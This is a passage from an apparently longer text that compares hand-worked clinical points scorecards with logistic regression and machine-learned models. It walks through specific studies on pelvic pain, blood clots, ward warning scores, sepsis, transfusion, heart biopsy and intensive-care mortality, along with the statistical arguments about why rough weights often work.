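This pattern, in which the risk is high when exactly one of two facts holds, is called exclusive-or. Let a scoring rule start from c points, add u for a foreign card and v for a foreign purchase, and flag any total above t. To flag both high-risk cases it needs c + u > t and c + v > t, and adding these gives 2c + u + v > 2t. To leave the other two alone it needs c ≤ t and c + u + v ≤ t, which gives 2c + u + v ≤ 2t. Both cannot be true, so no choice of points works. (A table that assigned high risk to a total of 1 and low risk to totals of 0 and 2 would get round the proof, but the trick generally breaks down once other facts add to the same total.)

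Adding the line "the two countries differ" to the scoring rule solves the problem completely. But someone has to identify that combination first, and 50 inputs form 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples.

Most interactions are far milder than exclusive-or. Suppose that each of two facts adds 1 to the log-odds on its own, and the two together add 3. If the four combinations are equally common, the best sum of separate effects assigns them −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 3. It captures 95% of the variance and keeps the groups in the right order.

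### A score for acute pelvic pain

Basta Nikolić, Vasin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Temporal Evaluation of a Tiered Clinical–Ultrasound Prediction Model*, measured several of these losses on the same patients, women who came to a hospital in Novi Sad, Serbia, with acute pelvic pain. The models were meant to predict urgent conditions, such as appendicitis or an ectopic pregnancy, that needed treatment or specialised inpatient care within 72 hours. The researchers built the models on 3,360 visits from 2013 to 2019 and tested them on 1,440 visits from 2020 to 2022 by women who were not in the earlier data. Of the test visits, 259 (18.0%) involved an urgent condition.

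The fullest model compared below was a logistic regression with 13 inputs and one interaction. It was fitted with a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero. To make the card, Basta Nikolić and colleagues gave each of the five continuous inputs a single cut-off, refitted the regression and rounded with B = 0.40. Two inputs received zero points. The remaining twelve lines give totals from −1 to 22.

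| Model | AUROC on later visits | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Four inputs: age, two blood tests, signs of an inflamed abdominal lining | 0.703 | 0.133 |
| Eight inputs, none from imaging | 0.841 | 0.106 |
| Thirteen inputs, five of them from ultrasound, and an interaction | 0.845 | 0.104 |
| The same inputs after banding | 0.788 | 0.115 |
| Whole-number points | 0.785 | 0.118 |

Dropping the five ultrasound findings and the interaction would have cost 0.004. Dropping four more inputs, among them the pregnancy test, would have cost another 0.138. The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to the loss. (Every woman in the study had an ultrasound, and the small difference does not mean that hospitals could do without it.)

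Banding accounted for 0.057 of the loss between the full model and the card, or 95%, and rounding accounted for the other 0.003. Basta Nikolić and colleagues repeated the rounding with other values of B, and the loss from rounding was 0.002 at B = 0.30 and 0.007 at B = 0.50.

The choice of cut-offs probably explains much of the loss of accuracy. The card gives points for a C-reactive protein level of 50 or more, but three quarters of the women had levels below about 46. The cut-offs for white blood cells, temperature and shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) also lie above the upper quartile, so at least three quarters of the women get the same points on each of these four measures. A woman with a C-reactive protein level of 2 gets the same points as one with 45, although the marker rises with inflammation. Extra bands would have made the card longer but might have recovered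 much of the loss, so the 0.057 loss is due to single, high cut-offs rather than banding in general.

The card was calibrated about as well as the full model. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close together, was 0.942 for the full model and 1.013 for the card. The card is less accurate because it ranks cases less well, and assigning new risks to its scores would not fix that.

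### What a loss of 0.06 did to decisions

The card was meant to pick out women at low risk. Basta Nikolić and colleagues decided in advance to use the highest threshold that caught at least 95% of urgent cases in the development data. A threshold of 0 or less caught 94.0%, so they used −1, the lowest possible total.

| Women classed as low risk | Number of later visits | Urgent cases missed | Sensitivity |
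|---|---|---|---|
| Score of −1 | 42 (2.9%) | 1 | 99.6% |
| Score of 0 or less | 161 (11.2%) | 8 | 96.9% |
| Score of 1 or less | 412 (28.6%) | 23 | 91.1% |
| Score of 2 or less | 629 (43.7%) | 40 | 84.6% |
| Full model, risk of 6.48% or less | 589 (40.9%) | 17 | 93.4% |

The resulting rule is nearly useless, and it is also odd. Only one finding on the card, a thickened fallopian tube wall, subtracts a point. A woman with only that finding scores −1 and counts as low risk, but a woman with no abnormal findings scores 0 and does not count as low risk.

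The gap between 2.9% and 40.9% overstates how much information the card lost, because part of the gap comes from the coarse steps between the card's totals. The full model can meet a 95% target almost exactly, though it fell to 93.4% on the later visits. A fairer comparison is between rules that clear similar numbers of women. At a score of 2 or less, the card clears slightly more women than the full model but misses 40 urgent cases, compared with the full model's 17.

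Measured by net benefit, the card's loss depends on the risk threshold for escalating care. At a threshold of 10%, the published counts give the card a net benefit of about 0.106, close to the full model's 0.108 and well above the 0.089 from escalating care for everyone. At 6.5%, the card gets 0.124, the full model 0.139 and escalating for everyone 0.123. Compared with escalating for everyone at that lower threshold, the full model would spare about 23 in every 100 women an unnecessary escalation without missing more urgent cases, while the card would spare about one. A hospital that acts at 10% would therefore lose little by using the card, but the card adds almost nothing for ruling out urgent disease, which was its purpose.

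These results come from one hospital's past records. Radiology reports supplied some of the inputs and also helped determine which cases counted as urgent, an overlap that may make all the models look more accurate than they are. This matters less when comparing the models, since all were judged against the same outcomes.

### Almost every resample gave a different card

Basta Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether similar data would have produced the same card. They used the bootstrap, which draws patients at random from the original data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the old one. They rebuilt the card from scratch on 800 such samples and got 798 different cards, only one of which matched the original.

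The least stable line was the interaction, which gives a point when a woman has both a positive pregnancy test and complex free fluid in the pelvis. Its points changed in 58.5% of the samples. Its coefficient was 0.264, and with B = 0.40 a coefficient between 0.20 and 0.60 becomes one point, so a fall of 0.064 would remove the line. The points for complex free fluid changed in 40.2% of samples, for a positive pregnancy test in 37.8%, for absent blood flow to an ovary in 30.1% and for a high white cell count in 28.6%. If those changes were independent, all five lines would keep their points in only about 8% of samples, before counting the other lines.

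Changing B did not help, with 785 different cards at 0.30 and 799 at 0.50. Removing the interaction reduced the number of different cards to 102, and 212 of the 800 samples reproduced the original card. The full model without the interaction had an AUROC of 0.844, so the interaction caused much of the instability while adding almost nothing to accuracy.

Individual predictions varied less than the cards did. The median difference between a woman's original risk and her risk from a resampled model was 3.4 percentage points. For 96.2% of the visits, at least 95% of the resampled cards agreed on whether the woman was low risk, but this is weak reassurance because the rule already put 97% of the visits in one category.

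A scorecard can predict well even when a slightly different set of patients would have produced different points. This instability matters when someone disputes a decision, because the hospital cannot defend the points assigned to each factor as facts about the disease.

### A score for blood clots

*Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score* (Nikolić, Ninković and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy. Its score predicts deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, after surgery for a broken hip. The data come from the same hospital and three researchers worked on both studies, so the results are not fully independent. The development set had 1,829 patients, 221 of them with a clot, and the test set had 412 later patients.

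The card has twelve yes-or-no items. Four are worth 2 points: age over 75, a raised D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting), low albumin and poor general fitness before the anaesthetic. The other eight are worth 1. Nikolić and colleagues sorted the coefficients into two tiers rather than rounding them by formula, and used clinical judgement near the boundary. This is why poor fitness, with a coefficient of 0.591, is worth 2 points and a raised C-reactive protein, with 0.584, is worth 1.

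| AUROC | Logistic regression | Whole-number score |
|---|---|---|
| On the development data | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Corrected for optimism by the bootstrap | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| On later patients | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The regression and the score use the same banded inputs, so the small gap between them reflects only the change of weights. The study's tables suggest that banding the inputs had already reduced accuracy. The AUROC of a single yes-or-no input is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, counting ties as half, so the published counts show how well each cut-off ranks patients on its own.

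| Blood test | AUROC of the measurement | AUROC of the single cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| D-dimer, cut at 500 ng/mL | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Albumin, cut at 35 g/L | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| C-reactive protein, cut at 5 mg/L | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The left column uses the development patients and the right column uses all 2,241, but this difference is too small to explain the gaps. The D-dimer measurement alone ranks patients nearly as well as the regression with all twelve banded inputs. A regression on the unbanded measurements might have done better than 0.83, so the card's true loss may be larger than 0.02. Comparing a score only with the banded regression behind it leaves out the loss from banding, which was 95% of the total loss in the pelvic-pain study.

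### Why rough weights work

Psychologists and statisticians noticed decades ago that the exact weights in a sum matter little. Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) and Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) even gave every input the same weight.

Take k uncorrelated inputs, each scaled to have the same spread, with optimal weights w₁ to wₖ. The correlation between the optimal sum and the equal-weight sum is

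r = Σw / √(k × Σw²).

Suppose the optimal weights are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Their sum is 9 and the sum of their squares is 19, so the correlation between the equal-weight sum and the optimal sum is r = 9/√(5 × 19) = 0.92. If the optimal sum has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the equal-weight sum has a correlation of 0.50 × 0.92 = 0.46. The weights matter even less when the inputs are positively correlated. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.3, r rises to 0.97 and the equal-weight sum's correlation with the outcome rises to 0.49.

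The argument depends on choosing the right inputs and the right direction for each. If the analyst subtracts an input with a weight of 2 instead of adding it, r falls from 0.92 to 0.51. If the analyst adds five useless inputs, it falls to 0.65.

The same formula explains the thrombosis score. If its twelve inputs were uncorrelated and equally variable, the score's points would have a correlation of 0.98 with the regression's weighted sum. Giving every input one point would lower the correlation only to 0.96. The real inputs are correlated and some are more common than others, so these figures are approximate, but they are consistent with the small loss that Nikolić and colleagues measured.

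Equal weights can beat fitted ones. A regression estimates its weights from limited data, and the errors in those estimates may exceed the differences between the true weights. When one of Dawes's examples used equal weights to predict how faculty would later rate graduate students, the correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for regression weights on cases not used to fit them. In another example, which used a personality test to separate neurotic from psychotic patients, regression did better, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Rough weights tend to work well when there are few cases and the inputs are similarly important, while fitted weights tend to do better on large datasets.

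### Many models that are almost as good

Wainer's and Dawes's argument compares one sum with another, so it does not explain why a sum should predict about as well as a model that can take any shape. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer an explanation based on the Rashomon set, which is the set of models in a complex class that perform almost as well as the best one. If this set is very large, it is likely to include a simple model.

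Their basic theorem concerns a large class of models and a simple class contained in it, such as all regressions with decimal coefficients and all cards with a few whole-number points. It assumes that at least one simple model has a true error, meaning its error on future cases, within γ of the best complex model's. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of n training cases,

training error of the best simple model ≤ true error of the best complex model + γ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2n)).

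A matching lower limit rules out a simple model that only looks good on the training data. For 10,000 cases, ε = 0.05 and the 419 billion possible cards counted earlier for the spam data, the last term is 1.2 percentage points, and the lower limit is 3.9 points below the true error of the best complex model. An analyst who finds the best card on the training data therefore comes close to what the complex class could have achieved.

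The argument depends mostly on the assumption, which nobody can check because it concerns errors on future cases. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge this and try to support the assumption in two ways.

One assumption is that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156. Semenova and colleagues call this set-up artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random. In their own measurements on real data, even the shares of good models that they describe as large are around 10⁻³⁷ per cent. At that rate, a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models, which is over 10²⁷ times the 419 billion cards.

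The other way is to assume that every good complex model has a simple model within a small distance δ, and that the loss is smooth, so that similar models have similar losses. If the set of good models is also large enough to contain neighbourhoods of radius δ, it must contain simple models, and a larger set contains more of them. For some pairs of classes, mathematicians can prove that one approximates the other. Step functions with enough steps can come as close as one likes to any smooth curve. But a card with five lines has very few steps, and it cannot approximate exclusive-or at all. An analyst who wants to know whether an accurate card exists therefore still has to find out, by trying, whether a card can come close to the good complex models.

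Semenova and colleagues also ran five learning methods on 38 public datasets, from logistic regression and single decision trees to random forests and boosted trees. Whenever the Rashomon set was large, the five methods had training accuracies within about 5 percentage points of each other. The methods sometimes also agreed when the measured set was small. The simple models were ordinary regressions and trees, not integer cards, and 5 points is large compared with the losses in the two Serbian studies.

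The result still gives analysts a quick way to judge whether to search for a simple model. Finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) therefore repeats the advice to run several standard methods first. If they perform alike, the search is more likely to succeed.

### Noisy outcomes

Large Rashomon sets seem to be common in medicine, lending and criminal justice. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to noise in the outcome. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on events that no record contains, such as a job offer, so people with identical records have different outcomes.

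Random noise in outcomes narrows the gap between models' error rates. Suppose one model misclassifies 10% of cases and another 15%, and noise then flips each outcome with probability ρ. An error rate of L becomes L × (1 − 2ρ) + ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the two error rates become 26% and 29%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. If the Rashomon set allows a margin of 4 points, it now includes the second model.

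Semenova and colleagues prove that such noise increases the variance of a model's loss. In the example, the first model's variance rises from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19. They also prove an upper limit on the gap between training error and true error, and this limit grows with the variance. An analyst who sees a wide gap will choose a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. For complete decision trees, Semenova and colleagues prove that a simpler class contains a larger share of good models, assuming among other things that every leaf of every good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly. For ridge regression, they prove that noise in the inputs, rather than the outcomes, increases the share of good models.

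Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets by flipping outcomes. As they flipped more, the best tree depth fell under cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on held-out parts of the data. On 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the model class became more complex. The researchers acknowledge that their case for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments and not on tight theory.

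They go further in their conclusion, calling it a false premise that opaque models are likely to be more accurate in high-stakes decisions. The proofs do not establish this, because their limit on overfitting also shrinks as the number of cases grows. With a million records, an analyst may be able to use a flexible model without overfitting much, even when outcomes are noisy.

Noise reduces the better model's real advantage if the outcomes themselves are random. If clerks recorded outcomes wrongly, only the measured advantage shrinks, and the model is still 5 points better at predicting what actually happened.

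### Rudin's claim and the replies

In her paper against explaining black boxes (journal version 2019), Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict for tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a meaningful fact. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, stating that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires an opaque model. The 2025 paper restates the claim for most tabular problems with noisy outcomes.

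Part of her evidence comes from her work, starting in 2007, on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data and redefine the problem. She concludes that the readable model made the whole project more accurate. A benchmark on fixed data would not measure this kind of gain.

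Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, gave the classic opposing view in 2001 when he wrote that accuracy generally requires complex methods. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was grading CART, his own tree-building program of 1984, which picks one split at a time and never searches for the best whole tree. Modern programs can do that search in seconds or minutes. She also thinks that Breiman counted little more than linear models and CART trees as simple. She counts any model that fits on an index card, including optimised trees and additive models with a separate curve for each input.

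This wider definition makes her claim easier to defend but less useful to someone choosing a scoring rule. The full model in the pelvic-pain study was a logistic regression with 14 terms, which anyone with a calculator could recompute, and it scored 0.06 higher than the card. The comparison included no opaque model, so the loss came entirely from making the arithmetic easy enough to do by hand. Rudin says that even simple scorecards can match opaque models in many applications "if they are optimized properly", and the pelvic-pain card was not, because it used fixed cut-offs and formula rounding. That defence is fair, but many cards in clinical use were built in a similar way.

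Another reply is that a learned model can use inputs that don't fit on a card. *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?*, a post on the statistician Frank Harrell's blog, compares two published models that predict death. One is a logistic regression on age, sex and common blood tests, each cut into fifths, with an AUROC of 0.87 for death within 30 days. The other is a neural network given 13,654 candidate inputs from a year of hospital records, with an AUROC of 0.93. The two used different patients and periods, so the difference of 0.06 is weak evidence about the methods.

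Patients with a predicted risk of 20% from the network had an actual risk below 10%. A hospital could correct the network's predicted risks using recent outcomes, but it could not improve the regression's ranking in the same way, so the post goes too far in arguing that poor calibration more than cancels the network's gain. Extra inputs also weaken the argument from noise, because variation that seems random given 20 inputs may be partly predictable from the whole record.

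### Where the argument fails

Rudin excludes images and language from her claim. She describes them as problems without noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and accepts that complex neural networks dominate there. But whether each input means something by itself matters more than noise. Death within five years is a very noisy outcome, yet a rule that predicted it from a chest X-ray by adding up points for single pixels would still fail. The edibility of mushrooms is not random at all, and the short mushroom card described earlier ranked them almost perfectly.

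A given pixel doesn't have the same meaning from one photograph to the next. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, a chair in the picture falls on different pixels, and the points a scoring rule assigned to the old ones are worthless. A pattern among thousands of pixels identifies the chair, which amounts to a very large interaction.

Free text has the same problem on a smaller scale. "Fever but no chest pain" and "no fever but chest pain" contain the same words. Any rule that adds points for words gives the two notes the same total, although a doctor would respond to them very differently.

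In a long time series, such as a heartbeat trace, the information lies in shape and timing. A ten-second recording from twelve leads, sampled 500 times a second, contains 60,000 voltages. Doctors recognise atrial fibrillation partly by the irregular spacing of the beats, which no single voltage reveals. A scoring rule could include "irregular rhythm" as an item, but something else has to detect the irregularity first.

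A card can also do poorly on tabular data when the columns interact strongly. An analyst who knows about the interaction can add a line for it, though this may make the card unstable, as the pregnancy-test line did to the pelvic-pain card. Otherwise, the only sign of the interaction may be that boosted trees do much better than every additive model on the same data, which is a reason to look for a missing line before giving up on a card.

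Many successful cards avoid these problems because a person has already done the difficult work of interpreting the raw data. The inputs to the breast-lesion card described earlier are words such as "spiculated" and "circumscribed", which a radiologist chose by looking at the mammogram. Nobody can write that process down as points. A neural network could supply the same words, and the doctor could then check every step the card takes to get from them to the risk, but not how the network chose them.

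## Head-to-head comparisons in medicine and criminal justice

Published comparisons of scoring rules with learned models report differences in AUROC that range from zero to about 0.07. The learned model usually has more inputs than the rule, or more detailed ones, so the difference reflects the extra information as well as the more complicated formula.

### Warning scores on hospital wards

Nurses on general wards use early warning scores to spot patients who may soon need intensive care. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives up to 3 points for each of seven observations: respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, use of supplemental oxygen, temperature, systolic blood pressure, heart rate and level of consciousness. A patient who takes 22 breaths a minute gets 2 points, an oxygen saturation of 95% adds 1, and a heart rate of 112 adds 2. If everything else is normal, the total is 5, which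 is the usual trigger for an urgent review.

eCARTv5 is a gradient-boosted tree model for the same task. It has 97 inputs, including blood tests, age, nurses' assessments and trends such as the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours.

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the north-eastern United States. NEWS, its revision NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) are points scores. The study counts the three proprietary scores, eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, as AI. The outcome was death on the ward or a transfer from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, which occurred in 16,693 stays (4.6%).

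| Score | AUROC | Missed, lower threshold | False alarms, lower threshold | Missed, higher threshold | False alarms, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 (AI) | 0.895 | 2,704 | 59,772 | 3,982 | 33,971 |
| NEWS2 (points) | 0.831 | 2,974 | 93,489 | 5,769 | 39,588 |
| NEWS (points) | 0.829 | 2,638 | 101,246 | 5,455 | 40,253 |
| Rothman Index (AI) | 0.828 | 4,888 | 64,482 | 8,766 | 21,109 |
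| Epic Deterioration Index (AI) | 0.808 | 3,008 | 107,786 | 7,726 | 29,029 |
| MEWS (points) | 0.757 | 2,901 | 117,780 | 5,865 | 49,719 |

The last four columns count hospital stays and come from subtracting the paper's figures for correct alerts. The lower threshold is a NEWS of 5, or the cut-off on another score that comes closest to the same sensitivity for single readings. The higher threshold is a NEWS of 7, or the cut-off with the closest specificity. An alert counts as correct if the score reached the threshold at any time before the patient deteriorated. (The paper's abstract gives NEWS an AUROC of 0.831, which is the figure for NEWS2 in its results.)

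At the lower threshold, eCARTv5 missed 66 more deteriorating patients than NEWS but raised 41,474 fewer false alarms. Per 1,000 stays, it raised 165 false alarms instead of 279, and both scores missed about 7 patients. At the higher threshold, eCARTv5 missed fewer patients per 1,000 stays (11 instead of 15) and also raised fewer false alarms (94 instead of 111). NEWS gave the earlier median warning at the lower threshold, 31 hours ahead compared with 22 for eCARTv5, but eCARTv5 warned earlier at the higher one, 11 hours ahead compared with 8.

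NEWS had practically the same AUROC as the Rothman Index and a higher one than the Epic Deterioration Index, so a hospital that buys an opaque score may rank patients no better than a nurse could by calculating NEWS by hand. Despite the similar AUROCs, the Rothman Index missed many more patients than NEWS but raised far fewer false alarms. The Epic index did appear to outperform NEWS in two of three earlier studies, which defined deterioration differently.

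The test was not perfectly even, because clinicians could see the Rothman and Epic scores during the stays and may have acted on them, which could have changed the outcomes. The researchers calculated eCARTv5 and the points scores afterwards. The researchers' affiliations also include AgileMD, the company that obtained US regulatory clearance for eCARTv5.

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 1,769,461 stays at 21 hospitals not involved in building it. Predicting the same outcome, eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.834 and NEWS had 0.766. On 205,946 later stays, for which the software calculated eCARTv5 in real time, the figures were 0.828 and 0.767.

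These AUROCs are lower than in the six-score comparison, but the difference between the two scores is almost the same, at 0.068 and 0.066. Churpek and colleagues counted every reading, which tends to lower the AUROC according to Edelson and colleagues, who drew one reading at random from each stay. The two studies share several researchers and both include Yale's hospitals, so they are not independent confirmations of each other.

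The number of missed deteriorations and false alarms can be calculated from the sensitivity and positive predictive value in the validation paper. For every 1,000 readings followed by a deterioration within 24 hours, eCARTv5 flagged 518 at its lower threshold and raised about 5,200 false alarms on other readings. NEWS flagged 497 and raised about 8,700. At the higher thresholds, eCARTv5 flagged 386 with about 2,300 false alarms, and NEWS flagged 280 with about 2,500. Of eCARTv5's high-risk alerts, 86% were false alarms.

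### Two claims of equal accuracy

Some studies report no loss of accuracy from using a points score. In *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score*, Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) built a score called STEWS to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, up to six hours ahead. They used 51,712 ward admissions at the University of Utah's hospitals, 301 of which involved sepsis. The inputs were age, sex and summaries of the vital signs over earlier hours, such as the lowest blood pressure in each interval. They divided these inputs into fifths, fitted a logistic regression, and converted its coefficients into points from −5 to 5.

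When the cut-offs were set to catch 90% of the hours that preceded sepsis, the points score and the regression both had a positive predictive value of 5.1%. A statistical test showed that the two values differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

In the test data, 5% of the hours preceded sepsis, so an alarm that sounded every hour would have had a positive predictive value of 5.0%. In 1,000 hours, STEWS would catch 45 of the 50 that preceded sepsis and raise a false alarm in about 840 of the other 950, so about 5% of its alarms would be correct. On the same patients, NEWS reached 5.3%, and SIRS, an older checklist of four signs of inflammation, reached 6.7%. Turning the regression into points could hardly have lowered its positive predictive value, so the comparison gives little reason to think that converting a good model into points is harmless. The comparison also leaves out any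 loss from banding, because the regression used the same fifths as the points. Kotter and colleagues rebuilt the score for each of 96 random splits of the data, so there is no single version of STEWS for a hospital to adopt.

The evidence for a score that predicts blood transfusion during surgery is better but incomplete. Eyth, Borngaesser and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Risk Model to Predict Intraoperative Blood Transfusion*, studied 816,618 patients at two American medical centres. They developed the score on 205,200 operations in the Bronx, 2.0% of which required at least one unit of red cells. Its 24 yes-or-no items, each worth 1 to 16 points, cover the type and length of the operation, anaemia, clotting and general health.

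The score's AUROC was 0.93 on the development data, 0.92 on later patients at the same centre, and 0.90 on 542,964 patients in Boston. Eyth and colleagues also built three machine-learned tools from the same data. They describe their score's accuracy as "comparable" to these tools in the results but "better" in the conclusion, and the article itself gives no figures for the tools. If the learned tools were given the same yes-or-no items as the score, they could not have used the detail in the original measurements, and similar accuracy would be less surprising.

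The AUROC of 0.93 is also partly due to the mix of patients. The data include many minor operations in which almost nobody loses much blood, and these are easy to tell apart from heart surgery. The score does less well within a single kind of operation. Of 215 liver transplant patients, 65% needed red cells, as did about half of those the score classed as low risk.

The AUROC understates how much worse the score performed in Boston. With the cut-off fixed at 30 points, sensitivity fell from 87% to 60%, so the score missed about 5,300 of the 13,163 patients who received blood. Differences in the records probably contributed. In the Bronx, 45% of transfused patients had moderate anaemia on record, compared with 0.8% in Boston, and the difference for low albumin was similar. A patient whose record lacks a test result cannot get points for it.

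### A biopsy score and the forest behind it

Basile, Polte and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation and validation of a machine learning-driven score*, compared a points score with the learned model they derived it from. The score predicts whether a heart biopsy will produce a diagnosis. The biopsy is taken through a vein and carries some risk, but it led to a diagnosis in only 154 of 775 heart failure patients in Gothenburg.

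The researchers trained a random forest on dozens of inputs and used it to rank the inputs. They then used AutoScore, the program described earlier, to make a scorecard from the top nine, and adjusted the card's cut-offs using clinical judgement. Most of the nine record where an MRI scan shows abnormal heart tissue. The others are thickening of the heart muscle, kidney function and NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart.

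| Test | Points score | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg patients held back for testing; forest has all inputs | | |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Brier score | 0.081 | 0.051 |
| Diagnostic biopsies among the fifth at highest predicted risk | 72% | 87% |
| 171 patients in Milan; forest has the card's nine inputs | | |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Brier score | 0.184 | 0.181 |
| Diagnostic biopsies among the fifth at highest predicted risk | 77% | 83% |

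In Gothenburg the card's AUROC was 0.04 lower than the forest's, its Brier score was clearly worse, and it was less reliable for the patients a doctor would be most inclined to send for a biopsy. In Milan the two models were nearly equal, but the hospital had supplied only the card's nine inputs, so the researchers had to retrain the forest without the others. Basile and colleagues take the Milan result as a sign that the card keeps most of the useful information. The result shows that a forest gains little over a card when both use the same nine inputs, but not how much the missing inputs would have helped the forest there.

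Anyone reading the card can see that some of its points look odd. It gives 10 points for the absence of abnormal tissue at the front of the left ventricle, although such tissue was more common in patients with a diagnostic biopsy (55%) than in the others (4%). It also gives 4 points for good kidney function and none for severe kidney failure, although the paper's text lists reduced kidney function among the factors that raise the score. The forest may contain similar patterns, but nobody could find them by inspecting it.

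### Better cards for intensive care

GroupFasterRisk, the successor to *FasterRisk*, lets the user limit the number of measurements on a card while allowing several bands for each. The user can also require the points to rise steadily as a measurement gets worse. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) used GroupFasterRisk to predict death in hospital among intensive care patients. They built cards on 30,238 patients from the public MIMIC III database and tested them on eICU, a separate database of patients from many American hospitals.

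| Score | Measurements used | AUROC, MIMIC III | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk, short card | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk, medium card | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk, long card | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | not available | 0.873 |

OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE IVa are existing scores for the severity of a patient's illness. On the eICU patients, the short card matched SAPS II using seven fewer measurements, and the long card came within 0.009 of APACHE IVa using 102 fewer. Zhu and colleagues could not calculate APACHE IVa on MIMIC III because that database lacks the admission diagnoses the score requires.

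The scores differed more in calibration than in ranking. Among women in the eICU data, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.99 for the short card, 0.80 for APACHE IVa and 0.53 for SAPS II, which predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred. A hospital could correct poor calibration by assigning new risk percentages to the scores, so calibration is a weaker argument for the new cards than ranking is.

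Zhu and colleagues also trained random forests, boosted trees and other learned models on all 49 candidate measurements. The random forest had the highest AUROC, but it used about a million parameters, while the cards used at most 82. The researchers describe the cards' performance as comparable. In their abstract, they go further and promise scores "as accurate as black boxes", which the random forest's higher AUROC does not quite support.

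These cards are complicated for rules meant to be worked by hand. The medium card divides age into five bands, which score from 0 points for patients up to 45 to 13 points for those over 80, and it has several bands for most of its other measurements too. A doctor could fill it in on paper but would not memorise it. The bands avoid much of the loss caused by using a single cut-off, which ruined the pelvic-pain score.

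### Pooled evidence

Individual studies may be unrepresentative, partly because researchers who build a new model prefer to publish comparisons in which it performs better. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) therefore collected 282 comparisons of logistic regression with machine learning from 71 clinical studies. They measured each difference on the scale ln(AUROC/(1 − AUROC)), so that a gain does not look smaller just because the AUROC is already high.

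In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in logit AUROC between machine learning and logistic regression was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18). If logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.75, that interval corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.78 for machine learning. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning was ahead by 0.34, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.75. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage therefore came from studies with weak methods, such as testing a model on data used to build it.

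A more recent meta-analysis, *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025), reaches a similar average with much less precision. It pools 14 studies, with an average AUROC of 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for the best machine-learning method in each study. Taking the best of several methods tends to favour machine learning. The difference on the logarithmic scale was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. At a starting AUROC of 0.75, machine learning could therefore be anywhere from 0.02 worse to 0.06 better. The review concludes that there is no significant difference, but its data cannot rule out a gain nearly as large as eCARTv5's over NEWS. Three quarters of the 28 studies it examined had a high risk of bias, and none assessed calibration.

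Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that it is a mistake to look for one method that is better in general. They expect logistic regression to do well with small samples, noisy data, few inputs and roughly linear effects, which describes many clinical datasets. They expect machine learning to do better with large samples, many inputs, strong interactions and measurements over time. They would rather money went to more complete and accurate records than to more elaborate models.

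Hu and colleagues also point to gaps in the 2019 review. Of its 71 studies, 56 did not report calibration, and only one reported a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. The review did not investigate why the differences varied from study to study. Researchers also disagree on whether a logistic regression with a tuned penalty counts as machine learning, so the same model can appear on either side of the comparison.

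A more basic limitation for someone choosing a scoring rule is that these reviews compare machine learning with logistic regression rather than with cards. A tie between those two doesn't account for the loss from banding and rounding, which was 0.06 for the pelvic-pain card.

### COMPAS and a rule with two inputs

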